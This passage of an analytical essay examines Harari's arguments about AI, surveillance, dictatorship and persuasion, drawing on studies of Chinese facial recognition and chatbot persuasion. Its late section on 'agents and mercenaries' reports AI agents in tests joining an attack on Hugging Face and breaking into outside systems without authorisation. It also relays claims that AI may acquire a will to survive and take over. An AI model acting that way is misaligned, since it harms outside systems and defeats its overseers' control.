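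| Catches 50% of planners, wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else | 500 | 500 | 9,999 | 4.8% |

Almost everyone on both lists is innocent, because there are 9,999 innocent people for every planner. The stricter setting flags far fewer people but misses half of the planners.

Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because a program that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 other people would accuse about 100 innocent people. But Anastasopoulos and Lian gave good reasons to doubt that anyone can predict dissent that well. People who know what the police are looking for leave their phones at home or invent new slang, so last month's data becomes a poor guide. Local officials may also hide warnings to look competent, or exaggerate them to look vigilant.

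Even the cruder setting could help a ruler who doesn't mind frightening innocent people. It narrows the search from 10 million people to about 101,000, including 90% of the planners. Anastasopoulos and Lian replied that false accusations breed anger and waste police time. Their main example is China's strict Covid policy, which the government abruptly relaxed in December 2022 after protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper. The example gives their argument some support, but the health codes were meant to find infections, not dissidents, and the policy was also straining the economy.

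Harari had described a false alarm of this kind in the Atlantic essay. In October 2017, he wrote, a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software misread the words as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the error. Harari presented the story as a preview of what billions of people might experience. It also shows that a surveillance system can be oppressive without being accurate.

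### Where surveillance works

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising a person whom the police already suspect. The best evidence that this helps a dictatorship comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of unrest across China with records of local police purchases. Places with more unrest bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The four economists therefore could not simply compare places with much AI and places with little, because the places with the most AI had often had the most unrest.

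Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police do not control. Some combinations of conditions, such as rain and thunder, make protests more or less likely. Weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places differ) in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half, but cameras alone did not reduce it. Police departments that had bought AI later hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

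The police had still chosen where to buy the technology, so some other feature of those places might explain the result. Those places may have had more capable local governments, for example, but AI bought by other agencies had no comparable effect, which makes that explanation less likely. The estimate of a quarter is also fairly uncertain, and two of its four versions narrowly miss the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues said they did not think China owed its political stability mainly to AI.

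That caution fits what has happened since. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitoring project that has recorded rising numbers of protests in China even as surveillance has grown. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. This doesn't contradict the weather study, since there might have been even more protests without the cameras. The paper also describes repression on a previously unimaginable scale in Xinjiang, where the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghurs.

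They expect the greatest change in countries that are only now becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building up neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informants before it added AI. Another government can now buy the cameras and software as a package, but not the informants. It also needs people who will act on what the cameras record. Lian made this point in a second article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), which argues that a dictatorship's police and soldiers can shirk, disobey or defect. In Iran, cameras used to detect women without headscarves didn't stop women from going without them, and didn't prevent the enormous protests of January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

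It is less clear how much money AI saves a dictator. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance, and the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found is consistent with that. Law considered it still uncertain whether China's total spending on public security had fallen. He cited a Taiwanese estimate of 1,331.7 billion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Total spending may not fall if a government buys more surveillance as it gets cheaper.

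### Outgrowing democracies

Beraja and colleagues found that repression can also stimulate innovation. They followed facial-recognition companies after their first police contract from a place with recent unrest. Within two years these companies were producing about ten more software products than before, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the new products were for shops and other commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Other companies did not seem to lose out.

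The likely reason is that the police have a lot of data. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), the economist David Yang, one of Beraja's co-authors, attributed China's lead in facial recognition to the surveillance data that the state passes to private companies. A company that trains its software on police video can use what it has learned in a product for shops. This is close to what Harari predicted. Many people had once dismissed China as a copycat, as a guest recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China*.

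Still, this is only one industry, and a police state is bound to be an unusually good customer for it. Beraja and colleagues acknowledged that most of the new products were small improvements rather than major inventions. They also noted that democratic governments can stimulate innovation in the same way, as the American military did when it funded the research that led to the internet. Their results show that a dictatorship can innovate at the frontier of a technology it wants for itself, but not that its whole economy will grow faster than a democracy's.

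A more general argument for centralisation comes from economic theory. Hayek claimed that much useful knowledge stays with people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) asked what would happen if AI could extract it. Their model has a headquarters and a local entrepreneur, such as a café chain and the manager of one of its cafés. The two assets, the café and the manager's knowledge of how to run it, are worthless without each other. Both sides can put in effort to make the business more valuable. Each keeps half of the extra value its effort adds to the joint business, plus half of any increase in what it could earn alone.

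As long as the knowledge exists only in the manager's head, the manager should own the café. If headquarters owned it, neither side could earn anything alone, so the manager would have less reason to make an effort and headquarters would have no more reason than before. AI changes this if it can turn the knowledge into something headquarters can own, perhaps by recording what the manager does and learning from it. Headquarters could then own both the café and the knowledge, and the better owner would be whichever side's effort adds more value. AI also lets one headquarters handle information from more cafés. In the model, AI therefore makes central control possible in more cases, and sometimes more efficient.

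Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predicted larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and found early evidence largely consistent with this. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, they pointed to growing concentration in retail, finance and utilities. That is weak evidence about AI, since large retail chains were expanding long before current AI systems existed. The slides also list reasons why some decisions might stay local, such as physical skills and rare situations that are hard for AI to learn, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig set these aside because the workshop was about AI powerful enough to overcome them.

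The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI might just as well move knowledge from the centre to local managers. A café chain's headquarters staff know a great deal about marketing and supply chains that a café manager does not. If AI gave the manager that knowledge, the café might not need the chain. He also cited Shopify, a platform that supplies small shops with payment and logistics tools but leaves business decisions to them. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether many people can get powerful AI or only a few organisations can.

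Goldfarb had good reason for "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. A café chain that makes bad decisions loses customers to its competitors, but a dictator can forbid competition. The model also leaves out managers who send headquarters false figures because they fear prison, which was Farrell's objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig supplied the argument missing from Harari's claim that AI can favour central decisions, but the central decision-maker in their model is a company, and a democracy can have very large companies. They warned that such companies could turn their economic power into political power through lobbying and control of the media. That would endanger democracy from within, even if no dictatorship became more efficient.

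## How Harari's warnings changed, 2018 to 2026

The October 2018 Atlantic essay in which Harari explained why AI might favour centralised systems also contains a prediction he has since abandoned. He told the many people who feared AI would disobey that they should instead fear it because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". Eight years later he was telling audiences that AI makes its own decisions and that humans might soon lose control of it.

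### Obedient machines

In 2018 Harari thought a robot rebellion was unlikely in the coming decades. In science fiction, robots often become conscious and then try to kill everyone, but he saw no particular reason why machines should become conscious as they grew more intelligent. He worried instead about hordes of bots that would play on people's fears and hatreds "at the behest of a human elite".

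Harari may well have been right about consciousness, but that doesn't mean programs will obey their makers. A program can do something its makers forbade without feeling anything, as long as it has a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it. The essay even described a program that surprised its makers, Google's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in four hours and then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion. It won 28 and drew the rest, with moves that looked strange to people. Harari used this to argue that machines would take creative jobs. By July 2026 he had changed his mind about what this kind of evidence meant. He told Antonio Jiménez Barca of El País, in *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath* (2026), that the related program AlphaGo had invented a new way to play Go, and he used this to argue that AI is an agent with ideas of its own.

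The essay did describe one way people could lose control. They would come to trust algorithms more than their own feelings, as they already trusted Google to find information, and would eventually be unable to make many decisions for themselves. But this scenario involves people handing over their authority for convenience, and doesn't require any machine to disobey them.

### A formula for hacking humans

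Harari returned to Davos in January 2020 with an equation, printed in the World Economic Forum's text of the speech, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020):

B × C × D = AHH

In the equation, B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the "ability to hack humans". The equation summarized Harari's 2018 Davos argument about algorithms that know people better than they know themselves.

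He also applied the formula to relations between countries. In twenty years, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing might know the medical and sexual history of every politician, judge and journalist in another country. That country would become a "data-colony", which a foreign power could control without sending soldiers. Harari stressed that this would require only AI far more primitive than rebelling robots.

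He can't have meant the equation literally, since it has no units, but multiplying the three factors implies that if any one is zero, so is the result. Data and computing power would therefore give nobody the ability to hack humans without a good understanding of biology.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan distrusted Harari's biology most. In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), published in Current Affairs, she accused him of sacrificing science to sensationalism and presenting speculation as certainty. She also thought his account of living things owed more to Silicon Valley ideology than to biologists. Her criticism seriously weakens the 2020 speech, because inferring from a racing pulse that a person is excited is much easier than inferring which party they will vote for, let alone how to change their mind.

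### From bodies to words

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following spring Harari changed his account of how AI would influence people. In an essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* (2023), his argument no longer depended on sensors or brain science. He argued that laws, money and religions consist largely of words, so a machine that had mastered language had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation". He added that it could win people's trust by seeming to be their friend. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that a chatbot was conscious and lost his job after saying so in public.

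Harari also argued, as he has ever since, that AI can help to make a more powerful AI, whereas a nuclear weapon cannot invent a better one. He asked governments to require safety checks before companies released powerful systems to the public, as they do for medicines, and to make every AI disclose that it is one. He rejected the objection that these rules would let dictatorships get ahead, arguing that releasing AI without rules would cause social chaos, which would benefit autocrats and ruin democracies. In 2018, by contrast, he had argued that a country that respected privacy risked falling behind one that didn't.

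In March 2023 he had also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

### What persuades voters

Harari's 2020 formula implies that AI should persuade people best when it knows a lot about them, whereas his 2023 essay implies that language is enough and that AI should do well even with strangers. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 make it possible to compare these predictions.

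*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) measured how much conversations with 19 language models changed the views of almost 77,000 British adults across 707 political issues. The strongest setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by about 26. Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Training and instructions made much more difference, mainly because they got the model to fill its messages with factual claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the strongest setup roughly three claims in ten were wrong.

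*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. The chatbots relied mostly on polite argument and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

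An earlier trial fits the formula better. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, education, politics and a few similar details, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of cases, excluding ties. Without those details, it had no clear advantage over humans. The trial was far smaller than the British one, so it is weaker evidence about personal data, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

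The results support Harari's general worry but count against his formula, because AI changed political opinions with essentially no biological knowledge of the people it was talking to. None of the experiments used heart-rate data or years of browsing history, which might work better than a short questionnaire. The effects were also far weaker than the "emotional puppet show" of the TED talk, though even smaller ones could decide a close election. A four-point shift on a scale does not equal a four per cent shift in the vote, and the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, which most voters may never do.

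### The dictator's own problem

Harari gave his most careful account of AI and dictatorship in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age onwards. He repeated his efficiency argument from 2018 but added that AI threatens dictators too.

One reason is that a ruler cannot frighten software. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* says, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Harari's example was Russia, whose constitution promises freedom of speech. Every Russian official knows not to take the promise seriously, but a chatbot that has learned the constitution might. He wondered how engineers could teach a machine to both respect a text and ignore it.

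This seems the weaker of his two main arguments. A government frightens people because it can't edit their minds, but it can retrain a chatbot, block certain questions or filter the answers, as Chinese companies already do. Like terror, these methods sometimes fail.

His better argument is that a dictator who depends on one system for information can become its puppet. He imagined a security algorithm waking a ruler at four in the morning to report that the defence minister is planning to kill him, and to ask for permission to kill the minister first. If the ruler agrees, he may be letting the software choose his government, but if he refuses, he may be killed within hours. He cannot check the report independently because he has spent years removing everybody who might have contradicted the official information.

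The Roman emperor Tiberius was in a similar position after he withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control the information that reached him. Democracies are harder to capture this way. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, Harari said in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He concluded that dictatorships are "far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover".

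The Roman case also suggests a defence. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a letter to him about Sejanus, whom he then had executed. A modern dictator could buy two competing systems, or keep several intelligence agencies that distrust each other, as many dictators have. That would give up some of the efficiency that was supposed to be the advantage of putting everything in one place.

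*Nexus* also defends democracy differently from the TED talk. In 2018 Harari said that democracies won the twentieth century because they processed information better. In the book he said that their greatest strength is that they can correct their mistakes. Voters can remove a bad government, courts can overrule it, and journalists and scientists can show that it was wrong. He compared the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was reported on the radio within hours, with Chernobyl, which the Soviet authorities tried to keep secret.

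This answers much of Farrell's objection that dictators get bad data. By making error correction central, Harari in effect accepted that faster computers would not solve that problem. But he also kept the older claim that AI may give centralised systems an advantage, and the book doesn't settle which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on the task, since error correction matters less for recognising a face than for deciding how much grain to take from a province.

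Democracies could lose this strength as well. A judge cannot easily overturn a decision that nobody can explain, and Harari doubted that the European Union's "right to an explanation" would be enough once very complicated systems decided on loans and prison sentences, according to SuperSummary's *Nexus*. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* mentions another weakness he saw, that bots and misinformation could make free public conversation impossible.

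### Agents and mercenaries

Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* reports that Harari was already calling AI an "alien agent" rather than a tool in interviews about the book. By 2026 this had become his main message. At Davos in January, he said that a knife is a tool because a person decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it. AI, he said, is a knife that can decide for itself and invent new kinds of knives. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he also told the audience about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who supposedly hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and weak, and took it. Harari said leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but not with AI.

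He had therefore dropped the link between disobedience and consciousness. In the same speech he said there was "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, but he still expected them to take power, through bureaucracy. In the talk *The next 50 years* he called AI a "bureaucratic native", better suited than humans to the laws, accounts and regulations that societies depend on. In 2020 he had expected that within "a couple of decades" nobody would understand the financial system. At Davos in 2026 he thought it might take ten years.

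Events that summer counted against his 2018 prediction. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

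AI does not always obey, but these agents were using unapproved means to pursue tasks that people had given them, whereas Vortigern's mercenaries had decided on a new goal. At Davos, Harari said that AI agents had shown they "can acquire the will to survive", which would be closer to what the mercenaries did, but he cited no experiment. Jerry Kaplan discussed the incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* and still thought that people who predict disaster are mistaken.

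Harari discussed the subject with the journalists Maria Ressa and Carole Cadwalladr in London on 5 October 2026. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) takes its headline from a remark that reverses the order of his fears in 2018: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human." He told them that AIs are "agents, not tools", and that history and evolution offer no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, just as chickens don't control humans.

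The comparison leaves out that humans, unlike chickens, design the intelligence they are worried about and have courts and auditors. People can also check work that they couldn't have done themselves. K-News' *Харари* (2026) reports that Harari, in a speech in Prague, gave mathematical proofs that nobody can follow as a sign of lost control. Yet a simple program can check such a proof line by line if someone has written it in a formal language. Most political decisions have no equivalent test, so no program could check whether an AI was right to advise starting a war.

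Harari has been less definite about when humanity might lose control than some headlines suggest. In August, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed him after recently speaking to Elon Musk. *ИИ нас победит* ("AI will defeat us", 2026), ИноСМИ's Russian version of the interview, says in its introduction that humanity could lose control as early as 2028. As quoted in El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Harari said only that "we could have crossed some critical thresholds" by then. He did think AI would take over within ten years if development continued as it was, but he denied that this was inevitable. He also noticed that Musk had predicted an AI takeover in ten years while worrying about a civil war in Britain in twenty.

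### The people who own the machines

Some critics think Harari gives machines too much credit and doesn't hold their owners responsible enough. The review in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* argues that AI remains a tool that depends on goals set by humans. The summer's incidents weaken that argument, since people set the goals and the agents still resorted to break-ins that nobody had asked for. But people also chose to build the agents and run the tests, and saying "AI will take over" makes it easy to forget those people. In the Guardian, Killian Fox found it curious that a book about information and power says so little about capitalism.

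The complaint became sharper in November 2026, when Harari discussed the future with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft published the conversation as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), and the paperback of *Nexus* carries Suleyman's praise on its cover. A week later, the Turkish writer Kalaycı (2026), in *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, placed both men in the ideological camp of monopoly capital.

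Harari is harder on the companies than this implies. He told The Economist that Musk was irresponsible to call an AI takeover inevitable while running one of the largest AI companies. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abé, 2026), another version of an interview by the same journalist, has as its title his view that big technology companies regard compassion, empathy and democracy as irrelevant.

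He also still fears the concentration of data, and now applies that fear to whole countries. In *The next 50 years*, he said that Rome could not move Egypt's wheat fields to Italy and Britain could not move Malaya's rubber plantations to Cornwall, so even strong empires left some power in the provinces. An AI empire could keep nearly all the data and code at home. It could also sell weapons and government software abroad and, unlike Queen Victoria with her rifles, switch them off if the buyer misbehaved.

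This warning is hard to reconcile with the one about agents. A switch that disables every exported system gives its owner a great deal of control, but the switch may not work if AI is about to escape human control. Harari might reply that the empire will come first and AI will escape later. In that case, a country deciding what to do this year should worry mainly about the owners, as he did in 2018.

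### What he asks for now

Harari does not want to stop AI. In London he said that people should use existing AI systems in medicine and transport, but should not race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 he had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

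He is most insistent about legal personhood. A legal person can own property, open a bank account and sue. Companies already have this status, but humans have always made their decisions. He said in *The next 50 years* that Argentina's government had announced plans to grant legal personhood to AIs, which would allow companies with no humans in them. The prospect of such companies is also his best answer to critics who say he ignores owners, because a company run by software could leave a court with nobody to punish.

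He wants AI companies to spend much more on safety. He estimated that they now spend about $100 on making systems more powerful for every $1 on making them safe, but didn't say where the figure came from. He also wants other countries to build their own systems while they can. His advice to India is the title of a 2025 piece in The Week, *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans*.

At TED, Harari asked engineers to keep data dispersed and everyone else to know their own weaknesses. He now directs most of his requests to governments. His proposal on legal personhood is specific enough for a parliament to vote on, but the ban on superintelligence is vaguer. When he signed the statement, he recommended "controllable AI tools" as the alternative, but he now says that anything that is not an agent is not AI. There is also no obvious point at which a slightly better version of an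 existing system becomes superintelligence.
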